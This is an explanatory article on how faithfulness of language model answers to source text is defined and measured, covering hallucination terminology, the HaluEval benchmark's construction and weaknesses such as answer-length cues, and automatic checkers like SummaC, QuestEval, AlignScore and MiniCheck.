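# Faithfulness of language model answers to long, noisy or multi-turn source text, and how it is measured

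## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to a source text?

People use large language models to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and turn recorded conversations into notes. In these tasks, the model's answer should be based on the source text it receives, which may be a document, a transcript, a set of search results or the conversation so far. An answer is faithful if the source text supports every statement in it. Models can write fluent but unfaithful answers. Researchers usually call these failures hallucinations, a word they also use for factual errors when there is no source text.

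Suppose that someone who missed a meeting gives a model these lines of transcript and asks what the team decided about its workshop:

> Ana: Ninety-five people have signed up, and the projector is away for repair until the 15th. Ben: Then June 12 won't work. Let's move the workshop to June 19. Ana: Agreed, if the city renews our permit. Ben: I'll ring the caterer once we know.

"The team moved the workshop from June 12 to June 19, provided that the city renews the permit" is a faithful answer, even though it rewords the transcript. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) exclude paraphrase from their definition of hallucination, along with anything a reader can infer from the document. "The workshop will take place a week later than planned" would also be faithful, since the reader can work out the delay from the two dates.

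*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for how much inference a faithful answer may contain. Put "According to the source" in front of the statement and ask whether an ordinary hearer would agree. The test is harder to apply in one of the paper's examples, where a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer gives 558 minutes for the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Not every hearer does, so the line between inference and outside knowledge depends partly on what the hearer already knows.

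"The workshop stays on June 12" is a contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the source text.

An unsupported addition is a statement that the source text neither supports nor contradicts. In the answer "The team moved the workshop to June 19, a federal holiday in the United States, provided that the city renews the permit," the remark about the holiday is an unsupported addition, even though it is true and the team may be glad of the warning. An invented detail, such as a move to a bigger hall, would also be an unsupported addition.

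Researchers disagree on whether an answer may add true information that is not in the source, and annotators often disagree about harmless additions. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge. In their study of BBC articles, all three annotators marked some added material in 73.1% of the summaries written by journalists. However, more than 90% of the additions made by the models of the time were wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes tolerance for additions as very low in summarization and higher in open-ended conversation, where designers also want engaging replies.

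The answer "Ninety-five people have signed up, and the projector is away for repair until the 15th" contains nothing false or unsupported, but it is useless to the person who asked because it leaves out the new date. Leaving out relevant source content is called an omission. Faithfulness as defined above does not prevent omissions, because an answer that says very little can easily avoid unsupported claims. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". The benchmark therefore disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request, even if the document fully supports them.

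Omissions are also harder to define than the other errors. A checker can go through an answer statement by statement, but has no such list of what is missing. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, a study of hospital summaries, split the problem into two judgments about each sentence of the patient's record: whether it belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. What belongs depends on the summary's purpose. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two language models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models agreed at a Cohen's kappa of only 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement reached 0.662, though with a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A count of omissions therefore means little without a stated standard of importance.

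The categories can overlap. "The team moved the workshop to June 19" omits the permit and so presents a conditional plan as settled, which the transcript does not support. Fox and colleagues found the same thing in clinicians' notes, where "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

### When the source text is wrong

Faithfulness is agreement with the source text, whereas factuality is agreement with the world. The two usually go together when the source is accurate, but an answer that repeats an error in the source is faithful without being factual.

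*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers Paris, its answer is true but unfaithful. The faithful answer is Mars, even though it is false. A careful model could reply that the document says Mars but the games were in Paris. This gives the reader both pieces of information, though the correction still comes from outside the document.

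If a source is accurate, a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from the source or from the model's memory. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) therefore uses source texts written to be false, so that the faithful answer is always untrue and a model can't produce it from memory. Recalling facts and staying faithful to a source also develop separately as abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro above its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual questions answered from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), but below it on answers that had to rest on a given document (69.0% against 74.2%).

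The question doesn't always make clear which standard applies. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher would probably call this an error, but a researcher in general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues argue that every test of hallucination needs a "conflict policy", a stated rule for which source of information takes precedence when two disagree; in summarization, it is the document.

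Their scheme then labels each claim, meaning a single checkable statement in an answer, as true, false or unknown under that policy. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Faithfulness is stricter because it requires the source to support every claim. Judged against the transcript alone, the holiday remark would be unknown, so it would not be a hallucination by their definition but would still be unfaithful.

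Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Jacovi and colleagues refer to faithfulness as factuality "with respect to given context". Bang and colleagues complain that surveys of factuality and surveys of hallucination both cite HaluEval, a widely used hallucination benchmark, without distinguishing the two ideas.

### The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Many papers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic hallucinations. The term hallucination came from machine translation, where, according to Liu and colleagues, it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Maynez and colleagues brought the intrinsic/extrinsic pair into wide use for summaries in 2020, and distinguished the two by where the wrong material came from.

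An intrinsic hallucination, in their sense, misuses material from the document. One of their articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for the London mayoral election and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A system summarised it with the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but does not say that he had held the office. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the document, such as the first name "Nigel", which another system gave to Goldsmith.

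In 2022, Ji and colleagues changed the definitions to the ones now most familiar, in which intrinsic output contradicts the source and extrinsic output is neither supported nor contradicted by it. These usually give the same labels as the earlier definitions, but the labels differ when a claim misuses words from the article without strictly contradicting it.

The larger shift in terminology came with general-purpose chatbots, which often answer without a source document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". Bang and colleagues kept the old terms but use "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data and "intrinsic" for content inconsistent with the input, including content the input doesn't support. *Why Language Models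 Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for anything that contradicts the user's prompt, such as an answer that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds.

The remark that June 19 is a federal holiday shows how far the meanings have drifted:

| Definition | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | The holiday remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | misuses material in the source | brings in material from outside it | extrinsic |
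| Ji and colleagues | contradicts the source | source neither supports nor contradicts it | extrinsic |
| Bang and colleagues | contradicts the input or lacks support in it | inconsistent with training data | intrinsic |
| Kalai and colleagues | contradicts the prompt | contradicts training data or external reality | neither |

The old and new senses are both still in use. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) follows the survey by Ji and colleagues, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows Bang and colleagues. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) prefer "in-context" and "in-parameter" hallucination, which make clear what the answer is judged against. A rate of "extrinsic hallucination" can't be interpreted without knowing which definition was used. "Contradiction" and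 "unsupported addition" are less ambiguous terms.

### How a source text reaches the answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, including the instructions, the source text, the earlier conversation and the answer as it is written. The documents that Jacovi and colleagues use average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000.

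The model writes by next-token prediction. From everything in the context window it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. In the notation of Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, the model computes

P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, C, Q),

where C is the source text, Q the question, and yₜ the next token of the answer. This loop has no built-in step that compares the finished sentence with C. The source text matters only so far as it moves the probabilities.

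It moves them through attention, a weighted reading of earlier tokens. At each step the model gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ for its relevance to the current position, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

It then blends the information from those tokens in these proportions, and repeats the operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers. The transcript contains both "June 12" and "June 19", so to write the correct date for the workshop, the model has to draw on the later one and on Ben's words about moving.

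The probabilities also depend on trained-in knowledge, which the model absorbed in training rather than from the source text. During the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text. Huang and colleagues describe how it learns grammar, facts about the world and some ability to reason by doing this. The model stores all of this in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so researchers also call it parametric knowledge.

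A source text can conflict with what a language model learned in training. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the source is about Paris 2024, but the model's trained-in knowledge favours "Tokyo". They measure the source's influence by computing next-token probabilities with and without the source text. If the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same, the source had little influence.

Software often selects the source text. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and gives them to the model, which answers from them. The search may find the wrong passage, or the model may misstate the right one, and only the misstatement is a failure of faithfulness. But an answer that is faithful to the wrong passage is still little use to a lawyer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, labels an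 answer "misgrounded" if it cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it reports the case accurately.

### Long, noisy and multi-turn sources

The workshop transcript is a few lines long and easy to follow. Many real sources are harder.

In a long source, the passages relevant to a question can be far apart. For example, a tenant might give a model a ninety-page lease and ask how much notice she has to give. The general rule is on page 12, and an exception that applies to her is on page 71.

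Source text can be noisy, a term that covers both colloquial language and corrupted text. For example, a speech-recognition transcript of a plumber explaining a repair over the phone may be full of false starts and have "fifteen" where he said "fifty". The source text is then wrong, like the document that puts the Olympics on Mars, but the error is accidental, and a reader may be able to guess the right figure from the rest of the call.

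A source text can also be multi-turn, where a turn is one message by the user or the model. Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel room for two, mentions a few messages later that her sister is coming as well, and finally asks what the stay will cost. The source text is the whole conversation, so the price must cover three guests rather than two. A single reply may be impossible to check on its own. Rashkin and colleagues discuss the reply "he was 25 years old", which a checker can only assess after using the earlier turns to expand it into the full statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album "Wonderwall Music" came out. The conversation also contains the model's earlier answers, including any mistakes in them.

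## How does HaluEval test for hallucination, and what do its scores show?

HaluEval is a collection of 35,000 texts for testing whether language models can recognise hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write most of the hallucinations. Researchers were still using it in 2026.

Li and colleagues built 30,000 of the texts from three existing datasets, taking 10,000 items from each. The items are questions with short Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA, conversations with a few related facts from OpenDialKG, and news articles with human-written summaries from CNN/Daily Mail. Each item already had a right answer, and ChatGPT wrote a wrong one. The other 5,000 texts are ordinary ChatGPT replies to general requests, which people checked for errors.

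### How the errors got in

To make a fake answer, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the question, the passage and the right answer, and told it to write something plausible but false. Their prompt described several kinds of error and gave examples. In one example, the passage describes a nine-mile byway near Morehead, Kentucky, that drivers can reach from U.S. Highway 60, the historic Midland Trail. The question is which highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the fake is "U.S. Highway 70".

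The ways of going wrong depended on the task:

- In answers to questions, ChatGPT could contradict the passage or invent something, misunderstand the question, be too general or too specific, or draw a conclusion that the passage doesn't support.
- In conversations, it replaced a name with a similar one, a dissimilar one, or one of a different kind altogether. "Christopher Nolan was the director" became "Steven Spielberg was the director".
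- In summaries, it could add something true that the article doesn't support, make something up, or contradict the article.

ChatGPT wrote two false answers for each item. Li and colleagues gave it all the instructions in one prompt for the first answer (the "one-pass" method) and piece by piece over a conversation for the second. They then showed ChatGPT both answers and asked it to pick the correct one. The examples in this prompt included a correct option, as in a choice between Highway 60 and Highway 70, but the two answers ChatGPT had to choose between were both false. ChatGPT therefore picked the false answer it judged more convincing, and that answer went into the benchmark.

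Li and colleagues concede that the quality of the fakes depends on how well ChatGPT follows complicated instructions, and that they still need quality control. Some of the labels look doubtful by the standard of faithfulness. Just over half of the fake answers to questions (5,102 of 10,000) belong to the "too general or too specific" type. For example, "a federal highway" would be too vague to be a useful answer to the Zilpo Road question, but the passage supports it.

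The right answers can be doubtful too. One example in the summary prompt uses an article about an injured chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park. The fake summary places the animal in "a Cardiff park" and the right summary places it in "Cardiff Bay", but the article as printed in the prompt never mentions Cardiff. Read strictly, both summaries contain an unsupported addition. Maynez and colleagues found such additions in most of the journalists' summaries they studied, so a benchmark that treats human-written summaries as right by default probably contains many of them.

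### Can models spot the fakes?

In the main test, Li and colleagues randomly picked either the right answer or the fake one for each item, showed it to a model, and asked the model whether it contained hallucinated information. Random guessing scores about 50%. They also tried three variations on ChatGPT: supplying relevant facts, asking it to reason step by step first, and showing it the right answer alongside the fake one.

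| Accuracy (%) | Questions | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 |
| Claude 2 | 69.78 | 64.73 | 57.75 |
| GPT-3 | 49.21 | 50.02 | 51.23 |
| Alpaca 7B | 6.68 | 17.55 | 20.63 |
| ChatGPT, facts supplied | 76.83 | 73.80 | not tested |
| ChatGPT, step-by-step reasoning | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 |
| ChatGPT, right answer also shown | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 |

The scores in the first two columns, for questions and conversations, come from standard prompts that don't show the model the passage or the related facts. It has to judge the answer by "world knowledge". ChatGPT's 62.59% on questions therefore mostly measures what it remembered, so it is a test of factuality. Only the summary test and the variation with supplied facts are relevant to faithfulness to a source text.

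Giving ChatGPT relevant facts raised its accuracy at detecting hallucinations by 14 points on questions, but by less than 1.5 points on conversations. Li and colleagues suggest that extra knowledge doesn't make a swapped name much easier to spot. Step-by-step reasoning helped a little with summaries, which a model can compare with the article, and hurt slightly on the other tasks. Showing ChatGPT the correct answer alongside the one it was judging reduced its accuracy to chance on questions and summaries, which Li and colleagues attribute to how closely the hallucinated versions resemble the correct ones.

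Alpaca, a small open model, would score about 50% if it simply couldn't tell the fake answers from the right ones, but it scored 7%. The resemblance between the answers therefore can't explain its scores. It more likely lost points because it often failed to give a usable "yes" or "no".

The paper's breakdown of ChatGPT's mistakes is also hard to use. It lists 3,106 missed fakes of the type that adds true but unsupported information to a summary, but elsewhere the paper counts only 2,614 fakes of that type in the whole benchmark.

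### Recognising an error and making one

These percentages measure how often a model correctly judges whether a text contains a hallucination, not how often the model itself hallucinates. ChatGPT's 58.53% on summaries means that it misjudged about 41% of the summaries it was shown, some written by people and some by a model instructed to include errors. A model could be poor at judging such summaries and still write accurate ones, or the reverse.

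*UHGEval* (2023), an early critique, questioned whether errors generated on request reflect the mistakes that models really make. The "too specific" fakes give good reason to doubt it, as does the conversation set, where 8,330 of the 10,000 fakes replace a name with a similar one. Li and colleagues' prompts and ChatGPT's filtering produced those proportions, and there is no reason to expect the same mix in ordinary use.

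The filtering also makes the test harder for ChatGPT in particular, because it kept the fakes that ChatGPT itself rated as convincing. This may partly explain why Claude 2 scored seven points higher than ChatGPT on question answering.

To find out how often a model makes errors, researchers have to check answers it wrote itself. Benchmarks such as *FaithBench* (2024) collect errors from such answers.

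### Why 19.5% is not a base rate

The 5,000 general replies come closer to this, since ChatGPT wrote them without being told to make mistakes. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5%). The labelling looks careful, because three people judged each reply, the majority decided, and agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.811).

Li and colleagues chose the requests from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca. They had ChatGPT answer each instruction three times and kept the 5,000 with the least similar answers, reasoning that a model that gives conflicting answers is probably making things up. If they were right, 19.5% overstates how often ChatGPT hallucinated across all 52,000. Even if they were wrong, the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT hallucinates in ordinary use, because it covers only the tenth of one instruction set that ChatGPT answered least consistently.

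The part of HaluEval built from user requests also doesn't measure faithfulness. For example, one request is "Retrieve the oldest photo of a cat", and ChatGPT replied with a daguerreotype supposedly taken by Antoine Claudet in 1840. The request came with no source text for the reply to contradict. The labellers used search engines and marked whatever was false, unverifiable or irrelevant.

Li and colleagues used the same 5,000 replies as a fourth recognition test. Only 19.5% of the replies contain a hallucination, so a program that always answered "no" would score 80.5%, which makes that the right baseline here rather than 50%. None of the eleven models in the main comparison beat it. The best, an older OpenAI model, got 80.42%. ChatGPT got 79.44%, though elsewhere the paper lists its score on this test as 86.22% without explaining the difference. Vicuna's 19.48% is almost exactly what a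 program would get by always answering "yes". Balanced accuracy, which averages the scores on faithful and unfaithful items, would have given both programs 50%.

### Answer length gives the label away

Li and colleagues told ChatGPT that a fake answer or summary could be only about five words longer than the right one, but they set no such limit for conversations. The five-word limit is loose for HotpotQA, where many right answers are just a name, because five more words can turn an answer like "Conservative" into a sentence.

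Several groups have since measured the difference in length between right and wrong answers, mainly on HaluEval's questions. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the right answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average. A rule that always picks the shorter of the two answers is correct 95.9% of the time, without using the question or the passage. ChatGPT scored 49.19% on the questions when it was also shown the right answer, so it evidently wasn't using length.

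*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tested how well word count alone separates fake answers from right ones, using the 10,000 HaluEval answers included in HaluBench, a later benchmark. It measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen fake is longer than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Word count scored 0.970. Keeping equal numbers of fakes and right answers at every length lowered the score to 0.500, as expected, but left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers.

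Wording is a second cue, because people wrote the right answers and ChatGPT wrote the fakes. *Reasoning Errors* trained a classifier to tell them apart from the words of the answer alone, and it got an AUC (the same measure) of 0.966. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, report 0.98 for a simple comparison of wording. Their figure is less relevant to the original test because they put the right answer and the fake in the same prompt, while Li and colleagues' main test shows only one of them.

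Models' natural errors also tend to come in longer answers, so the link between length and hallucination is not purely an artefact of HaluEval. *FlashAttention with Statistics* found that word count alone reached 0.702 on RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote normally from retrieved passages. On three sets of ordinary questions, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that rules based on answer length could rival far more elaborate detectors. But length is a much stronger signal on HaluEval, where its score of 0.97 means that it nearly identifies the hallucinated answers by itself.

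This matters most for detectors that learn from HaluEval. A model given only the yes-or-no prompt has little way to learn that long answers are usually the fakes, but a detector trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn it quickly. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 9,000 of the questions and 9,000 of the conversations, among other data. It scored 89.6% on held-out questions, ahead of the much larger GPT-4o at 86.6%. Some of that may be real skill at checking an answer against a passage, but it is impossible to tell how much without comparing answers of equal length. On the general replies, which it had not trained on, the detector scored 72.6%, less than a program that always answered "no" would get on the full set.

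Some later benchmarks have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that in Phantom, a set of questions about company filings, hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Changing one fact and leaving the rest of the sentence alone, as in the example that changes Highway 60 to Highway 70, avoids this. If ChatGPT had followed that example, length would not have distinguished hallucinated answers from faithful ones.

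HaluEval's sources are also short. The passage about Zilpo Road is two sentences long, and even a news article is short compared with a lease or a two-hour transcript. Later tests plant errors in summaries of whole novels.

### HaluEval-Wild

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, dropped the planted errors and had models answer real requests. They began with about 100,000 conversations that people had had with ChatGPT. Replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" suggested a difficult request, so they trained a classifier to find more requests like those. GPT-4 sorted the results into five types, and human experts checked the sorting:

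- requests for information that the model can't have, such as live news
- hard reasoning problems
- requests likely to draw out offensive or illegal content
- requests involving images, sound or video
- confused or mistaken questions.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues kept only requests on which Alpaca hallucinated, until they had 100 of each type.

GPT-4 scored each model's answers by comparing them with references it had written with the help of a search engine. An answer passed if it agreed with the reference or stated that the model couldn't do what the user wanted. The share of answers that failed ranged from 18.64% for GPT-4-Turbo to 99.20% for Alpaca.

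HaluEval-Wild's scores measure how often models make errors, unlike HaluEval's recognition scores, but they aren't base rates. Alpaca scored 99.20% because Zhu and colleagues had thrown out the requests it handled well. The other models faced the same unusually hard set, which Zhu and colleagues caution may not represent everyday use. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, which may have favoured GPT-4-Turbo. Because the requests come without a source text, HaluEval-Wild is less relevant to faithfulness than HaluEval, although it is closer to real use.

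### What a HaluEval score means in 2025 and 2026

HaluEval is still commonly used to measure how accurately models recognize hallucinations. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, defines its HaluEval score as the percentage of items that a model classifies correctly, and its sample question again comes without a passage. A later version, *aiXamine* (2026), averages the HaluEval score with those of six other tests to produce a single "hallucination" score. The other tests include trivia questions answered from memory and summaries checked against their source. A model can therefore raise its average by knowing more trivia, without reading any more faithfully.

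Some researchers do supply the source. The prompts in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, include the related facts for conversations and the article for summaries. Others use HaluEval to test the answers models write themselves. In *CHORD* (2026), models answer the questions using only the passage, and the planted fake answer is hidden from them and used later to help with scoring. In *MALM* (2025), GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and chose the one less prone to hallucination, or the more fluent one if neither had any. It preferred the paper's own system 79.4% of the time, which shows that the system did better than its rival but not how often either was wrong.

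Two papers can both report "85% on HaluEval" for quite different measurements. A reader needs to know at least whether the model judged answers or wrote them, and whether it was given the source text.

GPT-4o's low score on HaluEval's summaries may have less to do with its reading than with faulty labels, as in the chameleon example, where the summary labelled correct also contains an unsupported detail. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 61.9% on summaries, only about three points above ChatGPT in the original paper. It scored 72.5% on conversations, slightly below ChatGPT's 73.80%, and 86.6% on questions when given the related facts, about ten points above ChatGPT. The prompts and samples differed, so small gaps mean little. Still, GPT-4o was a much stronger model, and it scored above 80% on English summaries in *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a newer recognition benchmark.

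Some researchers have stopped using HaluEval to test detectors. *Reasoning Errors* excludes it from its evaluation because of the length and authorship cues, and treats either one as sufficient reason.

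## How do automatic checkers decide whether a source supports a claim?

An automatic checker, or detector, takes a source text and an answer and judges whether the source supports the answer. Most detectors compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and count the answer as faithful if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.5. The score may come from comparing sentences, from asking the same questions of both texts, from a small model trained for this task, or from a large language model instructed to act as a judge.

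Some methods of finding hallucinations don't use the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes two. One generates several answers and measures how well they agree, and the other reads the model's token probabilities or internal activations. Both look for signs of uncertainty. A model that misreads "June 19" as "June 12" every time may show no such signs, so a reliable check of faithfulness must compare the answer with the source.

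### Scoring pairs of sentences

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Recognising entailment is part of a task called natural language inference, and researchers were training models to do it long before people used chatbots. Such a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the source is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis, these outcomes correspond to an answer that is faithful, one that contradicts the source, and one that adds something the source doesn't support.

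The first attempts to check summaries with entailment models failed. In a 2020 test, an off-the-shelf model scored 52%, where guessing gets 50%. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to the length of the input, because entailment models are trained mostly on single sentences. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

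SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the highest score that any source sentence achieves, and then it averages these:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and N is the number of sentences in the summary. Suppose that the source has three sentences and the summary has two:

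| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Highest score | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The summary scores (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5, although no source sentence clearly supports its second sentence. Averaging can hide worse errors in longer summaries. For example, a summary with nine perfectly supported sentences and one invented sentence would score 0.9.

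Keeping only the highest score can also make a faithful claim look unsupported. In the workshop transcript, Ben says "Let's move the workshop to June 19" and Ana replies "Agreed, if the city renews our permit." Together, these lines support the claim that the workshop will move to June 19 if the city renews the permit. But Ben's line doesn't mention a permit, and Ana's doesn't mention a workshop or a date, so neither entails the claim alone. SummaC scores each line separately, so if the two lines scored 0.3 and 0.1, it would keep the 0.3 and treat the claim as unsupported.

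To compare detectors, Laban and colleagues put together six existing datasets of summaries with human labels. The share of faithful summaries ranged from 6.6% in one dataset to 90.6% in another. Plain accuracy would therefore have had the same weakness as on HaluEval's general replies, so they used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful items labelled faithful / all faithful items + unfaithful items labelled unfaithful / all unfaithful items)

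With 90 faithful summaries and 10 unfaithful ones, a detector that passes everything gets ½ × (90/90 + 0/10) = 50%.

SummaC's simple rule scored 72.1% on this measure. A second version, which learns to weigh all the scores for a summary sentence instead of keeping only the highest, scored 74.4%. The best earlier method scored 69.4%. Laban and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, which someone checking a new kind of document may not have.

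Splitting texts into sentences matters less when the entailment model is better. With a model trained on one standard dataset, the simple rule scored 56.4% when it compared whole texts and 70.3% when it compared sentences. Adding a second training dataset brought both scores to 72.1%. Scoring the source in blocks of two sentences should help with claims like the one about the permit, but it raised the learned version's score only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

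AlignScore, a detector from 2023, uses larger chunks. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that the method cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence of the answer against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores. Ben's and Ana's lines would normally fall in the same chunk, but a rule on page 12 of a lease and its exception on page 71 would not.

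AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task, but it could still score claims wrongly because of small differences in spelling or number format. A claim that misspelled the source's "Archduchess Marie Louise" as "Archduchess Mari Louze" still scored 0.965. When another source gave the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft", a claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, but the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. Wang and colleagues trained a new model on about a tenth as much data, after removing poor examples and adding examples with altered names and numbers. Their model gave the claim with the misspelled name 0.44 and the claim with "2000 ft" 0.86.

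### Asking both texts the same questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built a detector on this idea. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes its three steps. One model picks out names and key phrases in the summary and writes questions to which those are the answers. Another model answers the questions from the source. The detector then measures how similar the two sets of answers are.

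The detector might generate the question "When is the workshop?" from the summary "The workshop stays on June 12". The answer is June 12 according to the summary but June 19 according to the transcript, so the detector finds a mismatch. The two answers also show a reader where the error is, which a single entailment score doesn't.

If the summary mentions a bigger hall but the transcript doesn't, the question "Where is the workshop moving?" can't be answered from the transcript. The model that answers the questions must recognise this, or it will pick an unrelated phrase. *QuestEval* (2021) therefore lets the model answer "unanswerable".

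QuestEval also writes questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. This can reveal omissions, which the entailment methods above can't detect. For example, the question "What does the new date depend on?" can be answered from the transcript but not from the summary "The team moved the workshop to June 19." Like any method that counts omissions, QuestEval also needs a standard for deciding which missing information is important.

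Question-based checks are slow because they run several models many times. On news articles averaging 33 sentences, Laban and colleagues measured about 23 documents a minute for QuestEval and about 430 for SummaC. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *QAFactEval* that accuracy depends heavily on how the questions are written and on recognising unanswerable ones. They also found that combining questions with entailment scores worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the two methods miss different errors.

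### Small models trained on synthetic errors

Training a detector directly requires many examples of faithful and unfaithful claims, which are expensive for people to label. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write examples designed to make a detector combine information from several sentences.

One of its methods starts with a claim and breaks it into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together. If the fact is that a shop was open on Easter Sunday, the sentences could be "The shop opened every Sunday in April" and "Easter fell on April 20 that year." GPT-4 then writes a document containing both, which supports the claim. Leaving out one of the sentences gives a very similar document that doesn't support the claim, and GPT-4 checks that what remains doesn't support the fact. Because the same claim appears with both labels, a detector can't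 succeed by learning what false claims tend to look like, as it could with HaluEval's long fake answers.

The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset and trained MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they assembled from ten datasets of human-labelled claims. Nearly all the claims were written by models that had not been told to make errors. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents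 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

MiniCheck labels claims only as supported or unsupported, so it doesn't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, and it doesn't explain its labels. The benchmark also has few claims whose evidence is far apart in the source, so the result doesn't show that the training solved the problem of checking such claims.

HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is a detector from Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation. It scores a claim from 0 (no support from the source) to 1 (full support). The first version was an entailment model further trained on fact-checking and paraphrase data, and it could process only 512 tokens of source and answer combined. In one of Vectara's examples, the source is "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the claim is "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub". The pair scores 0.61,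 so the claim passes at the threshold of 0.5, although the source doesn't say that the drink was alcoholic or that the man drank it.

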